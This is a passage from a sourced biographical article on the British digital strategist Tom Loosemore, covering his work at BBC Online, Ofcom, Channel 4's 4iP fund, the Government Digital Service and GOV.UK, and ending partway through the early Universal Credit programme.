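# Tom Loosemore: from BBC Online to the Government Digital Service and Public Digital

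## Early career: BBC Online, Ofcom and Channel 4's 4iP fund

Tom Loosemore is a British digital strategist who has worked on websites and online services since the mid-1990s, mostly for public bodies. He is best known in the field for his part in the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central unit the UK government set up in 2011 to improve its online public services, and for leading the prototype of GOV.UK, the single government website. Earlier, he worked on internet strategy at the BBC, advised the communications regulator Ofcom, and ran 4iP, a fund for digital projects at the broadcaster Channel 4. He is now a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy he co-founded.

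| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Journalist on the UK edition of *Wired* magazine |
| Before 2001 | Launch team of Upmystreet, a local information website |
| 2001–2007 | BBC: head of broadband, later leader of the BBC 2.0 project |
| 2007–2008 | Ofcom: senior adviser for digital media, with a secondment to the Cabinet Office |
| 2008–2010 | Channel 4: head of 4iP |
| 2011–2015 | GDS: deputy director |
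| 2015–2018 | Co-operative Group: group director of digital services |
| Since then | Public Digital: founder and partner |

Most of the early dates come from his GOV.UK biography, *Tom Loosemore*, and Marketing Week's *Channel 4 poaches Ofcom executive* (2008), a trade news report on his move to 4iP. Sources closer to him make larger claims about his work at the BBC. His own firm, Public Digital, says he "devised" the BBC's internet strategy, while GOV.UK says he was "responsible for" it. Marketing Week describes him as head of broadband and then director of web 2.0 projects. All of these descriptions could be true of the same six years, but Public Digital makes the strongest claim and has the most to gain from it.

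Loosemore has spent much of his career arguing for three ideas, none of which he invented. A *user need* is something a person is trying to get done, and is the starting point for designing a service. Someone who has moved house needs the tax office to know the new address; a paper form is one way to do that, and probably not the best. *Agile* work means building software in short cycles, testing each version with users and changing the plan as the team learns. Previously, teams wrote a complete specification, handed it to a supplier and found out a year or two later whether anybody could use the result. A *multidisciplinary team* has all the skills a service needs, such as policy, operations, design and software, so a developer who runs into an awkward rule can ask the person who knows why it exists.

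### Wired, the sport site and the volunteer projects

Accounts of his first decade are patchy and differ on when he joined the BBC. The GOV.UK biography credits him with launching the BBC's first sport website before he took on its internet strategy in 2001, while Marketing Week reports that he joined in 2001 as head of broadband. Either he had worked there earlier or one of the accounts has compressed the timeline. Neither describes his work on the sport website.

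Loosemore's volunteer work is better documented. In the early 2000s he belonged to a loose group of London programmers and writers who built websites to make politicians easier to reach and to watch. According to GOV.UK, he "helped found" mySociety, the charity that grew out of this group in 2003. mySociety's *How did it all begin?* credits the idea to the journalist James Crabtree, who proposed a civic hacking fund, and to Tom Steinberg, who turned the proposal into an organisation. It does not mention Loosemore. But when Steinberg left in 2015, he thanked Loosemore in a farewell post, now on mySociety's blog, for "hacking together our very first web presence" and for his support ever since. "Helped found" is therefore fair if it means that he was a useful supporter of the charity from early on but did not run it.

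The group's best-known site is TheyWorkForYou, where people can look up what their member of Parliament has said and how he or she has voted. Volunteers launched it in June 2004, and mySociety took it over in 2006. mySociety's *About TheyWorkForYou* credits 22 people, including Loosemore, but does not separate founders from later helpers or record who did what.

The site used a program to copy Hansard, the official record of debates, from Parliament's website. The volunteers rearranged it so that each MP had a page and visitors could find their MP by typing in a postcode. Willison (2004), in *They Work For You*, a blog post from launch day, called the site the finest political hack he had ever seen. Hogge explains in *United Kingdom's TheyWorkForYou* that the site broke the law, because Hansard was under Crown Copyright and the volunteers had no right to reproduce it, and that officials later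 worked out a licence, with help from some of the volunteers, that made the practice legitimate.

Hogge's study is the closest thing to an outside assessment. She cites research from 2011 that put the site's audience at 200,000 to 300,000 visits a month. About one in five of the users surveyed were new to this kind of information and had not been politically active in the past year. Some MPs seem to have changed their behaviour, though not always for the better. In 2006 *The Times* suspected a few of speaking in debates just to raise their tally on the site, and mySociety rethought how it presented the numbers.

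In 2005, while at the BBC, Loosemore co-created BBC Backstage, which let outsiders reuse the BBC's headlines and links for non-commercial purposes. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Press Potlatch*, he said that amateurs had already been reworking BBC material without permission. One had made a copy of the news site that turned names such as Kofi Annan into links to Wikipedia, which was useful to readers but "completely against our terms and conditions". The BBC invited its maker in for a talk instead of suing him. By Loosemore's count, some 600 developers had gathered around Backstage two weeks after launch. He acknowledged that the BBC was giving up only a little control, over where its headlines and links appeared.

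### BBC 2.0 and the fifteen principles

In spring 2006 the BBC's director general, Mark Thompson, began to talk publicly about "BBC 2.0". The name played on "Web 2.0", the fashionable term for sites where visitors could publish, share and comment as well as read. Newswatch's *BBC heralds Web 2.0 era with new editorial strategy* (2006) reported that Thompson wanted the corporation to stop thinking of itself as a broadcaster with "new media on the side", and that Loosemore, then head of strategic innovation, was to lead a radical overhaul of the whole BBC website. Loosemore's superior, Ashley Highfield, told staff that sharing was central to the plan, and that people would share programmes, blogs and home videos and build the site around themselves.

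The project opened with a month-long competition for the public to design a new homepage (Belam, 2006, *The BBC launches reboot:bbc.co.uk*). "It is, after all, their website," Loosemore told Newswatch.

This work produced a list of fifteen web principles, which was circulating on a mailing list for content managers by January 2007 (Content Here, *BBC's 15 Web Principles*, 2007). Bellamy heard Loosemore talk about the list at a conference that spring and reproduced it in full in *BBC 15 Web Principles*. Loosemore marked the first two principles as "nicked from Google".

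Several of the fifteen concern what to build at all. Make products that meet audience needs; do one thing very well; make many small bets; and remember that people who come online late will want different things from the enthusiasts. (In the original, "your granny won't ever use Second Life", a virtual world then much in the news.)

The largest group of principles treats the BBC's site as one part of a wider web. Under these principles, the BBC should link to other good sites, use their tools, and do creative work beyond its own pages. It should join conversations in a relaxed tone and admit mistakes. Everything on the site should be permanently linkable, easy for Google to find, and reachable by many routes, such as person, place, topic or date. People should be able to put pieces of it on their own pages, with a link back. The BBC should point to discussions elsewhere on the web, and host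 its own only for a clear reason.

The rest are about standards. A site is only as good as its worst page. Designs may differ as long as users can find their way around. Sites should be designed from the start to be accessible to disabled people. Personalisation should be unobtrusive and transparent, because the data belongs to the user.

Loosemore kept coming back to four of these principles. In *The BBC's 15 Web Principles - 15 years later*, Terence Eden (2022) assessed whether each of the 15 was still good advice and whether the BBC still followed it. Eden is a technologist but says he does not use the BBC's services regularly, so his verdicts on the BBC are those of an informed outsider.

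*Meet audience needs* is an early form of the user need, but it also calls for anticipating needs that audiences have "not yet fully articulated". Asking people what they want is therefore not enough. Someone has to watch what they do and guess what they need, and the guess may be wrong. Eden agreed with the advice but thought the BBC followed it poorly. He singled out BBC Sounds, its audio app, as a product that seemed to serve what the BBC wanted.

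The full wording of the rule "Do one thing really well" adds "do less, but execute perfectly". A small company can adopt this easily, but the BBC offers news, recipes, school lessons and football scores, so it is hard even to say what its one thing would be. Eden's answer was that it depends on how you define a website. The rule works as advice to each team about its own product, but applied to the whole corporation it is close to an argument for closing things.

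Under the principle *Link to others' work*, the BBC should send people to a good page on a subject if one already exists, and spend its money on something else. Backstage applied the same idea in reverse, with outsiders building on the BBC's work. Eden found that fifteen years later, BBC News still rarely linked to the research it reported.

*Make many small bets.* The original wording is "Fall forward, fast", followed by instructions to iterate wildly, back successes and kill failures. The reasoning is that nobody can reliably predict which idea will work, so ten cheap trials teach more than one expensive launch, provided the failures end early. This applies the agile cycle to a whole portfolio of products. The principle's weak point is ending the failures. Eden accepted it for new services but rejected it for large established ones, and he noted that a few big BBC launches seemed to have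 failed without anyone ending them. *Revisiting the BBC's Fifteen Web Principles*, in which a web manager cut the list to ten for his office wall in 2011, leaves this one out.

Eden could hardly disagree with any of the fifteen principles, but found them observed "mostly in the breach" across the web. The wording had aged worst (he winced at the reference to a granny), along with the hope for discreet personalisation, since the BBC now presses visitors to sign in almost everywhere.

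Whether the principles were ever really the BBC's is disputed. When Loosemore published them, he wrote that the BBC board had signed them off and that they were "perpetually draft". The sign-off impressed people, including one blogger whose post *The BBC's Fifteen Web Principles* (2007) mentions it three times and observes that carrying out the list would require a fairly radical approach to engineering, organisation and editorial management.

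James Cridland, a radio executive, also praised the list, and joined the BBC later in 2007. In a note he later added to his post *The BBC's fifteen web principles*, he recalled finding out that they were really "Tom Loosemore's fifteen web principles", because senior managers either had not seen them or "vehemently disagreed" with them. A comment under Eden's review makes the same point more strongly, but it came from an account on what appears to be Cridland's own server, so it is safer not to treat it as a second source.

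Cybersoc's *tom's list*, written closer to the time, gives him some support. Its writer had played a small part in the early BBC 2.0 work and had sat through many internal presentations about it, but first saw the list when Loosemore put it on his blog. However, Seetha Kumar, the controller of BBC Online, issued ten guidelines in March 2009 that overlap with his. As paraphrased in *10 Steps to BBC web success* (2009), they cover a defined audience and need, doing one thing well, permanent addresses and accessibility, all of which are on Loosemore's list.

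The two accounts can both be right, since a board can approve a strategy that includes a list of principles, and the managers expected to follow them may never read it. Loosemore is the only source for the approval, and he did not say which board he meant. Cridland also arrived at about the time Loosemore, the list's main advocate, was leaving. Most likely, a board did approve the principles but the approval bound nobody, and some of the ideas survived because other people at the BBC shared them.

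### Ofcom, 2007 to 2008

Loosemore moved to Ofcom around mid-2007. Marketing Week reported in August 2008 that he had arrived just over a year earlier, and gave his title as senior adviser for digital media. The Lisbon Council's *Tom Loosemore* gives it as "digital strategy lead". The GOV.UK and Public Digital biographies do not mention Ofcom.

His task, according to Marketing Week, was to develop the public service publisher (PSP), Ofcom's proposal for a new body that would pay for public service material online much as the BBC does on television. Freedman, an academic critic of media policy, describes it as publicly funded, with no advertising, subscription or sponsorship. Ofcom's discussion paper *A new approach to public service content in the digital media age* had set out the idea in January 2007, before Loosemore joined. Ofcom dropped the plan in March 2008, after more than three years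 of consultation. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom Abandons Plans For PSP*, Ofcom's chief executive, Ed Richards, said the proposal had served its purpose by drawing attention to digital media.

The record of his own contribution is thin, consisting of a job title, given in two versions, and a project that his employer cancelled within a year. His secondment to the Cabinet Office had a more definite result. The Online Journalism Blog reported in July 2008 that he and the Labour MP Tom Watson had announced Show Us a Better Way that week. In this competition, the government released public data and asked people for ideas for using it, with a £20,000 prize fund to develop the best. The competition resembled Backstage, but used government data instead of the BBC's.

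### 4iP

Channel 4 is publicly owned but funded by advertising. In March 2008 it published *Next on 4*, a strategy for its future in the digital age, which led to 4iP (short for 4 Innovation for the Public), a fund to support websites, games and mobile services that helped people improve their lives. The fund also served Channel 4's own interests. Beckett (2008), in *4IP*, a post for the London School of Economics (LSE), pointed out that Channel 4 would lose its spectrum subsidy when analogue television ended in 2012, so it needed new ways to justify its place.

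4iP looks much like a small version of Ofcom's abandoned publisher, run by an existing broadcaster instead of a new institution. Loosemore took charge that October, when Channel 4 had just announced job cuts and given up its plans for digital radio. The LSE's *Channel 4 splashes the cash on new media* (2008) called the launch sombre. The post was friendly to Loosemore but raised the possibility that the money would end up with "half-baked Internet geeks" making charming things that the public ignored.

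4iP was designed to share costs with regional bodies. In the West Midlands, according to the Birmingham Post, it invested alongside the regional screen agency, Screen WM, which used its own digital media fund with support from the regional development agency, Advantage West Midlands. 4iP hired a business advisory firm in September 2009 to help its projects become financially self-sustaining companies, according to Advanced Television's *C4 4iP appoints adviser* (2009).

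Audioboo, a tool for recording short audio clips on a phone and publishing them immediately, became the most visible of these projects. Its founder, Mark Rock, told news:rewired that it grew out of work for Channel 4's radio venture. When Channel 4 cancelled the venture, 4iP put in some money, and Audioboo launched quietly in March 2009. Within weeks a *Guardian* reporter was using it to cover the G20 protests in London. Private investors followed, and 4iP converted its initial funding and a second grant into shares, according to *Audioboo secures investment and sets sights on radio revolution*. The company later renamed itself Audioboom.

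Help Me Investigate was a riskier idea. Paul Bradshaw, a journalism lecturer in Birmingham, wanted a site where anyone could pose a question of public interest, such as what a council spent on publicity, and strangers would help answer it. 4iP and the West Midlands screen agency agreed to fund it in June 2009. Bradshaw's case study, the Online Journalism Blog's *Crowdsourcing investigative journalism* (2011), describes an approach close to Loosemore's principles. The team decided that users wanted to break a question into manageable pieces, find people to help, and get an answer. Users did not much care about "telling stories", which is what journalists want to do. So the team made the site a project management tool, with journalism as a by-product. They also cut features from the first version, including ways to praise other users' contributions and pull in material from their blogs.

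By the end of a twelve-week trial, users had completed several investigations on the site, most of them small. In one, they looked into why a new bus company could run on an existing route under the same number. Bradshaw started a new version in 2011, and the project continued as a set of specialist sites, the fourth about the London Olympics.

Chromaroma, a game from the company Mudlark, gave players points for their ordinary commutes, using records from their Oyster cards, the smart cards for London's public transport. It was still under contract when 4iP closed, and it is unclear how it fared after that.

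Channel 4 closed 4iP in October 2010. GamesIndustry.biz's *Channel 4 closes digital innovation brand* (2010) described it as a £20 million fund that had backed 60 projects in two years and had £8 million left. Engadget's *UK's Channel 4 kills digital innovation fund* gave the same remainder, expressed as 40 percent of the fund, while MCV's *Widespread restructure sees digital divisions merge* put it at roughly £6 million.

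The £50 million announced in 2008 was a ceiling from the start. Channel 4's own wording, which the earlier LSE post quotes, was "up to £50M" over the next couple of years. Newspapers and trade sites then dropped the "up to", and Advanced Television was still writing of a £50 million fund in September 2009. The larger figure may also have included expected contributions from regional partners, since 4iP presented itself as a joint venture with them, but no breakdown has come to light. The recession then made it unlikely that 4iP would receive the full amount. According to Channel 4's *Report and Financial Statements 2009* (2009), television advertising fell by 12% that year and the broadcaster cut programme spending by more than £50 million. On the figures reported at closure, 4iP had spent or promised about £12 million, or £200,000 a project.

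Channel 4 said it was dropping the 4iP brand to make its digital commissioning more orderly. Its new chief executive, David Abraham, was merging the online, cross-platform and education teams. Stuart Cosgrove, the director of creative diversity, told MCV that digital commissioning had been "incoherent", scattered over five departments and four floors, but insisted that Channel 4 was not shutting anything down. Matt Locke, the acting head of cross-platform, said that the brand was going but that Channel 4 was as committed to digital work as before.

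Those assurances are hard to reconcile with another part of the plan. GamesIndustry.biz reported that the merged division would take on only projects that increased Channel 4's audience or revenue, and a site for investigating Birmingham City Council does neither. Channel 4's *Report and Financial Statements 2010* (2010) shows spending on original digital media outside the main channel rising from £8.2 million to £12 million that year. But 4iP was open for most of 2010, and Channel 4's education commissions moved wholly online in the same year, so the rise does not show that Channel 4 kept funding similar projects after 4iP closed.

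The people who had taken the money were surprisingly calm about 4iP's closure. Screen WM told the Birmingham Post that the scheme had always been a pilot, due to finish the following month, and called it a huge success. Screen WM was not a neutral judge, and the government was about to abolish the development agency that provided its share of the funding. Toby Barnes, who ran Mudlark, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Mudlark unaffected by 4iP closure, certain C4 will fund more games* that nobody was being harmed and that Channel 4 would honour its contracts. He still hoped for more work from the broadcaster, which may have softened his tone.

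Barnes was more positive about what 4iP had done. He called it Channel 4's "paramilitary wing", a place for trying things to see what happened, and said that Newspaper Club, a service that lets people print their own newspapers, would not have existed without it. He also thought 4iP had met a need for mid-sized funding. A small British company could find £10,000 to £30,000 for an idea, or £10 million or more once it had proved itself, but very little in between. 4iP's average of about £200,000 a project fell within that gap.

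## Building GOV.UK, 2010 to 2012

In 2010 the British government published millions of pages on hundreds of websites, most of which belonged to individual departments. Visitors had to know which department dealt with their problem before they could look for the answer. Two large sites, Directgov for the public and Business Link for companies, had taken over some of this material, but many departmental sites stayed open.

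Nobody knew how many government websites there were because officials had begun closing them in 2006 without a reliable list, and kept finding more, according to *Digital Britain One* (2011) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. In July 2010 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, counted 820 still open. Over the next year officials found another 200 and closed 576, which left 444. Martha Lane Fox, who reviewed the government's web presence in 2010, put the total that August at 920, according to *GOV.UK* (2012) by the anonymous blog Directgov Must Die.

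Loosemore gave a figure of 2,000 sites in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The audit numbers come close to that only if they include the 1,526 sites that officials had closed since 2006 as well as the 444 still open. His figure is therefore a fair total for the whole clean-up, but roughly double the number online when he began work, if not more.

### Lane Fox's letter

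Lane Fox was an internet entrepreneur and the government's "UK Digital Champion". Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, had asked her to review Directgov. She replied on 14 October 2010, the month Channel 4 closed 4iP, and went well beyond her brief. *Directgov 2010 and Beyond* (Lane Fox, 2010) made four recommendations. Directgov should become the front end for every department's online transactions, with the power to force improvements. Companies and charities should be able to build those transactions into their own sites. A central team should commission everything the government published online, and departments would eventually stop running websites. A new chief executive for digital should have "absolute authority" over the user's experience and control all online spending.

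The single domain was part of the third recommendation. Lane Fox wanted central government to go from about 750 web addresses to one, so that people did not have to work out which department they needed. She did not expect everyone to start at the home page. Only 12% of Directgov's visitors started at its home page, while 52% came from a search engine. Closures already planned would cut web spending from about £560 million a year to £200 million, and she thought it could eventually fall below £100 million.

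Maude said he was "minded to accept" Martha Lane Fox's proposals in full, subject to consulting colleagues (Maude (2010), in *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*). She had proposed making Directgov more powerful and was happy for its address to become the single domain, but the government switched Directgov off two years later.

Loosemore told MPs in 2018 that he "helped to write" Lane Fox's report, which he described as a very large stone thrown into "a fetid pond". *A GDS Story 2010*, the Government Digital Service's own history of that year, also lists him among Lane Fox's helpers. Lane Fox did not name any of them. She thanked an advisory group with members from the BBC, Google and elsewhere, and wrote that the recommendations were her own. Loosemore's claim to have helped is credible, but it is unclear how much of the text he wrote.

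In March 2011 the Cabinet Office merged Directgov with two of its own digital teams to form the Government Digital Service, with the civil servant Chris Chant in charge (Government Digital Service, 2011). By then Loosemore had been at work for months. Chant had asked him to assemble a team for a prototype and told him, "Get the people you need."

### Twelve weeks in Hercules House

The prototype was an *alpha*, an early version built to test ideas, and its makers called the project alphagov. The next stage, a *beta*, is a working version that real users try before the full launch. Loosemore, Richard Pope, David Mann and Jamie Arnold were the first to gather, in January 2011, in Hercules House, a government building near Waterloo station. About a dozen more people joined over the following weeks, most of them from outside government.

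The team began by trying to do too much. According to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2011*, they spent several weeks on ideas and prototypes before realising that the approach was wrong. "We have to do this properly," Pope insisted. They went back to user needs, ranked them largely using data on what people searched for on government sites, and kept only the top 100. They put each need on a card and grouped the cards on the wall.

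Work then ran in one-week cycles, with a short daily meeting and a weekly demonstration of progress, as Arnold, the project manager, described in the Government Digital Service's *Agile does work in government* (2011). But by the fifth week the team was short of people, and Arnold later wrote that he had been ready to give up his spreadsheets and work for the RSPCA, an animal charity.

Alphagov opened to the public on the night of 10 May 2011, a day late, though the official history gives the launch date as 11 May. Loosemore wrote in the Government Digital Service's *Alpha.gov.uk wrap-up* (2011) that the project took 12 weeks and cost £261,000. The team's page gives 14 weeks, which probably includes two weeks of recruiting and planning before the weekly cycles began.

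The site contained about 200 tools, including guides, calculators and short answer pages. The Government Digital Service's *About Alpha.gov.uk* (2011) describes the team's favourite example, a tool for people who had lost a passport. What they must do depends on whether the passport was stolen and which country they are in. A conventional guidance page has to set out every case, and the reader has to work out which paragraphs apply. The tool started with the questions, so someone whose passport had disappeared in Madrid would see only the steps for a British citizen in Spain.

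The team deals with the complexity once so that each reader does not have to. The method depends on getting the branches right. Pope's team built one version for people at home and another for people abroad, and used the visitor's internet address to guess which to show. Faulty location features, including some that failed overseas, then topped the list of problems users reported.

The whole design was based on three assumptions about users. The first was that they started at a search engine, so any page might be the first one they saw and each had to make sense alone. The second was that they wanted to spend as little time as possible on a government site, which favoured short answers over full explanations. The third was that they knew nothing about how the government was organised, which ruled out arranging the site by department, although departments did get their own pages for people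 who wanted to know about their work.

Testing supported the first assumption but not all of the design the team had based on it. Alphagov had a large search box and no menus for browsing. Loosemore wrote that he could have claimed the missing menus were a deliberate provocation, "but truth be told we ran out of time". In GDS's user tests after launch, people often failed to notice the search box and went back to the search engine they had come from. They also wanted categories and related links, partly to reassure themselves that they were in the right place. People who arrive deep inside a huge site need more of this guidance than people who start at its home page.

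### The critics

The most searching criticism came from Leisa Reichelt, a user experience specialist, in *Opportunities lost*, a post on her blog, Disambiguity. She admired the project's ambition but pointed out that the team, which claimed an "obsession" with user needs, had hired two people to analyse searches and nobody to lead on user experience, which involves studying how people use a product and designing around what they do. The team had also never said which users it most wanted to help. Search logs record what people type, but she argued that a team also has to sit with people to learn what confuses or worries them. She also objected that the team had put off making the site accessible to disabled people, apparently so that it would look exciting enough to win over officials.

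Pope conceded in a reply under the post that the process had not been user-centred in the strictest sense, but maintained that the product was. He wrote that the government's users are everybody, so the team had sorted its work by task instead of by type of person, and he gave the lost passport as an example. A commenter who had worked on the self-assessment tax return thought this proved Reichelt's point, since even a form meant for everyone has distinct groups of users with different needs.

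Reichelt had the stronger argument about method. In his own review two months later, Loosemore listed accessibility among the ten main problems and wrote that the site's visitors were disproportionately young early adopters, "simply not representative" of the people it would have to serve. Proper testing with a balanced panel came only after launch. GDS later hired Reichelt, who became its head of user research. But the argument about types of user went on. In March 2012 Ben Terrett, by then head of design, was so annoyed by posters of imaginary typical users that he tore a hole in a sheet of paper. The team stuck the sheet to a window above a busy pedestrian crossing, under the word "Users".

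Directgov's defenders also complained that Alphagov added extra clicks. One of them, commenting under the Government Digital Service's *Towards a simpler, smaller, nimbler, cheaper, better GOV.UK* (2011), gave the example of employment tribunals. Because Alphagov was for everyone, visitors had to say whether they were attending a tribunal or working on one. That step was unnecessary on Directgov, which was for the public. This is a weakness of replacing pages with questions, though it matters less for passports, where the answers change what people must do, than for subjects where most visitors want the same thing.

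There was also some resentment of outsiders. In the Government Digital Service's *The power of the disinterested* (2011), Jimmy Leach, a Foreign Office official and the project's editorial lead, acknowledged a "who do they think they are" reaction. A member of the alpha team admitted in GovLoop's *Alpha gorilla* that many civil servants had held the same ideas for years without the freedom to act on them. Directgov's record was better than its reputation among the newcomers. It had absorbed 287 other websites in three years and received 187 million visits in 2010–11, although user satisfaction had fallen from 84% to 72% over four years. Sarah Richards, who worked on Directgov and then on GOV.UK, wrote that the new site could not have appeared so quickly without the old one.

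The team answered most of this by saying that an alpha was supposed to be incomplete. The official history describes it as "about proving a point, not making a product". The Register's *Cabinet Office ends website test* (2011) criticised the alpha with the line "We built it...they didn't come", although the site had more than 100,000 visits in two months and nearly 1,000 people left structured feedback.

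Alphagov showed that a small team inside government could build a plausible website quickly and cheaply. James Weiner, one of the designers, recalled in the Government Digital Service's *Leaving GDS* (2012) that it convinced enough people across government for a larger version to go ahead. Loosemore's review reports no test of the same task on both alphagov and Directgov, so it doesn't show whether the public would find things more easily on the new site.

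### From beta to the switch

Work on the beta started within weeks. This time the team had so many cards that they had to spread them over the floor. The public beta opened on 31 January 2012 and ran alongside Directgov. The whole single-domain programme had a budget of £1.6 million.

Dickson (2012), in *New gov.uk website hits beta*, welcomed the GOV.UK beta. Simon Dickson, a web consultant, had helped set up the alphagov blog, so he was not quite an outsider. He liked the calculators and question-and-answer tools best, and mentioned that he had built one at the Foreign Office in 1999 to tell people whether they needed a visa. He noticed that there was still almost nothing to click on beyond the home page, and described this as the belief that Google is the homepage "gone fundamentalist".

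Users found mistakes, and the team fixed them in public. The beta listed Easter Monday as a Tuesday. A member of the public corrected the names of Scottish bank holidays by submitting a change to the site's code. In July the designers replaced a rotating display on the home page with a plain list of links, after complaints and some research. The team added better menus on 2 October, two weeks before the site replaced Directgov and 17 months after alphagov's users had first asked for them.

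GDS published its ten design principles on 3 April 2012, also as an alpha. They grew out of rules that the alphagov team had kept on cards on the wall and that Pope had written up a year earlier. One principle, "Do less", repeats a phrase from Loosemore's fifteen principles at the BBC. Another, "Consistent, not uniform", meant that pages should feel related, but a calculator need not look like a guide. Loosemore valued the principles because they gave each team member a basis for making decisions without asking permission. Terrett's team put them on a single web page because people rarely read design guidelines in enormous PDFs. Each principle had its own address, so the team could link a colleague to the one rule in dispute.

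GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link on 17 October 2012. Two team members had picked the date over coffee, after realising that their first choice fell during the party conferences. The developers redirected old addresses to new pages so bookmarks and search results would still work. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK* (2012), the site had 1,129,578 visits from 909,706 users on its first day, about as many as the two old sites had received together on the Monday of that week.

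Those figures show that the redirects worked, but they are weak evidence of whether people preferred the new site, since most had no choice. Visits also fell after the first week, and the three sites had counted their traffic with different software, as GDS explained in *Traffic trends to GOV.UK* (2012). Some early visitors thought the plain pages were a scam. A Citizens Advice adviser who helped people with benefit claims wrote that Directgov had given clear overviews, while GOV.UK had lists that were useful only to people who already knew the right term, which her clients often did not. Designers were more favourable, and GOV.UK won the Design of the Year award in April 2013 (Design Observer, *Big, Hairy, and Agile*, 2013).

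### What it saved

In *GOV.UK*, a blog post for the launch, Maude (2012) promised that the site would cost up to £70 million a year less than the services it replaced. But according to the 2011 audit, Directgov and the Business Link family of sites cost £59 million to run in 2010–11, and about £65 million in 2009–10, their most expensive year, leaving out some projects that other departments paid for. On those figures, the government could not have saved £70 million a year even if GOV.UK had cost nothing. Maude may have included other spending, but he did not itemise it, and he described savings from departments' own websites as additional.

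The claims for those departmental sites are stronger. The Cabinet Office put the saving at more than £60 million in 2013–14, as UKAuthority's *Big savings claimed for Government Digital Service* reported, and at £61 million the year after. GDS counted the costs that departments had published for their old websites, mostly for 2009–10, as savings once the sites had closed. The National Audit Office's *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014) found this evidence well documented and the starting figures reasonable. But for a separate GDS claim, about technology spending GDS had blocked or reduced, it found the evidence hard to follow and many of the calculations wrong.

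However, a department's old web budget is a narrow measure. Directgov Must Die was written by someone who worked for a public body with a call centre and disliked Directgov and GOV.UK about equally. It predicted that people who could not find enough detail on the new site would phone instead. If they did, call centres would have borne the cost, and a count based on web budgets would have missed it.

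### Who built it

Loosemore told MPs that he was "one of the founders" of GDS. Several people could say the same, and their parts were quite different.

| Person | Part in GDS and GOV.UK |
|---|---|
| Martha Lane Fox | Proposed the single domain and a powerful central digital team |
| Francis Maude | Gave the project ministerial backing |
| Chris Chant | Ran GDS at first and asked Loosemore to recruit the alpha team |
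| Tom Loosemore | Recruited and led the alpha team; deputy director in charge of the single website |
| Richard Pope | Product lead on the alpha; made early sketches and wrote up the first design rules |
| Jamie Arnold | Project manager on the alpha |
| James Stewart | Technology lead on the alpha |
| Mike Bracken | Executive director from July 2011; led GDS through the beta and launch |
| Ben Terrett | Head of design, from November 2011 |
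| Sarah Richards | Came from Directgov and created the role of content designer |

Bracken ran the organisation that turned the alphagov prototype into a national service, and Maude congratulated him and his team at the launch. The prototype itself was not his, since his appointment became public nine days after it opened. Terrett arrived later, about two months before the beta's release. Weiner, who was there for nearly all of it, remembered Loosemore as the person who brought people in and got permission to continue, and Pope as the one with "a very strong vision of what the website should be".

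## The Government Digital Strategy and the Universal Credit reset, 2012 to 2015

GOV.UK gave people one place to find out how to apply for a benefit or a licence, but the applications still ran on each department's own systems. GDS turned to the applications next. On 6 November 2012, three weeks after GOV.UK replaced Directgov, GDS published the Government Digital Strategy. Loosemore wrote it, according to Campaign4Change, a blog about government IT.

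The Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2012* lists the strategy's 16 actions. The most demanding of these required departments to redesign every service that handled more than 100,000 transactions a year and to give each one a manager with real authority. From April 2014, any new or redesigned service also had to meet a common standard. Departments had to hire their own specialists and put a "digital leader" on their boards. Loosemore told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2018 that the demand for digital leaders was very unpopular with permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, but that they all eventually complied.

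The threshold directed effort to the services most people used and left departments little room to argue about which ones counted. It also excluded services that only a few people used but that those people badly needed.

GDS started with 25 large services, called *exemplars*, which Maude announced in January 2013 as a two-year programme (Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2013*). One was Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone else. Its team cut 170 questions from the application, 49% of the total, which mattered because many carers were filling it in during the small hours. According to *A GDS Story 2014*, services passed 70% of the first 27 assessments under the full standard. Exemplars did better than other services, but GDS had helped to build them and its own staff carried out the assessments.

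### Spend control

Departments could have ignored most of this. Loosemore thought they listened because of *spend control*, the power of the centre of government to review and block their technology spending. He told the committee it was "the most important lever that GDS had", because it let GDS challenge departments before they signed contracts.

He described using it unevenly. The Home Office was keen to change in 2013 and 2014, so GDS visited every three months and otherwise left it alone. Departments attached to their billion-pound-a-year suppliers got "a much shorter leash".

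In January 2014 the government published the rules behind spend control. No IT contract could exceed £100 million without an exceptional reason, none would renew automatically, and new hosting contracts could last no more than two years. The systems integrator, the firm that makes different suppliers' work fit together, could no longer also provide a service in the same part of government, because it would then be checking its own work.

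In June 2013, GDS said it had contributed more than £500 million to government savings and attributed much of this to spend control. Auditors doubted its similar claims for the following year.

The Cabinet Office's veto also had limits. In October 2012 it rejected a £55 million plan for the hardware and networks behind Universal Credit, a new benefit combining six existing ones, because it thought the plan needlessly elaborate. It approved a £2 million substitute, but this was meant only to support a pilot, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still had no settled design for the whole country, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013).

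### Digital by default

*Digital by default* meant making online services so good that people who could use them would prefer to. Loosemore complained to the committee that some departments and ministers had wilfully misread it as online only. GDS had "huge arguments" with departments that wanted to hide their phone numbers. He thought hiding them would not even save money, because people who could not get help would turn up somewhere else in the system.

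According to Loosemore, GDS had worked out that a phone call cost about a tenth as much as a face-to-face meeting, and an online transaction about a tenth as much as a call. He wanted to spend some of the savings on helping people who could not manage online, but departments with shrinking budgets were tempted to keep the money and not provide that help.

He was especially upset to discover that DWP had made one service, which he did not name, available only online. He suggested that the minister had been a little too enthusiastic about the internet, and said GDS sorted it out "eventually".

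However, GDS and the Cabinet Office bear some of the blame. Brecknell (2016) reported in *Universal Credit undermined by early Treasury scepticism and lack of capacity* that the Cabinet Office's insistence on digital by default and agile methods had hampered Universal Credit. DWP added to the difficulty by choosing what the National Audit Office called a demanding interpretation of digital by default. It expected claimants to do almost everything online, including changing their bank details, which greatly increased the security the system needed.

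### Universal Credit before the reset

DWP planned to open Universal Credit to new claims nationally in October 2013 and move all existing claimants onto it by October 2017. It could not explain to the auditors how it had chosen the October 2013 date. DWP usually settled the policy before building the system, but that would have taken until April 2015, so it turned to agile development to save time.

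DWP had never run an agile programme as large as Universal Credit, which grew to more than 1,000 people. The policy staff were in London, much of the development was in Warrington, and programmers in India wrote a lot of the code. Developers started work long before the detailed rules existed. The Cabinet Office later told the auditors that DWP had never properly adopted agile before the reset. That is plausible, though the Cabinet Office also had an interest in believing it.

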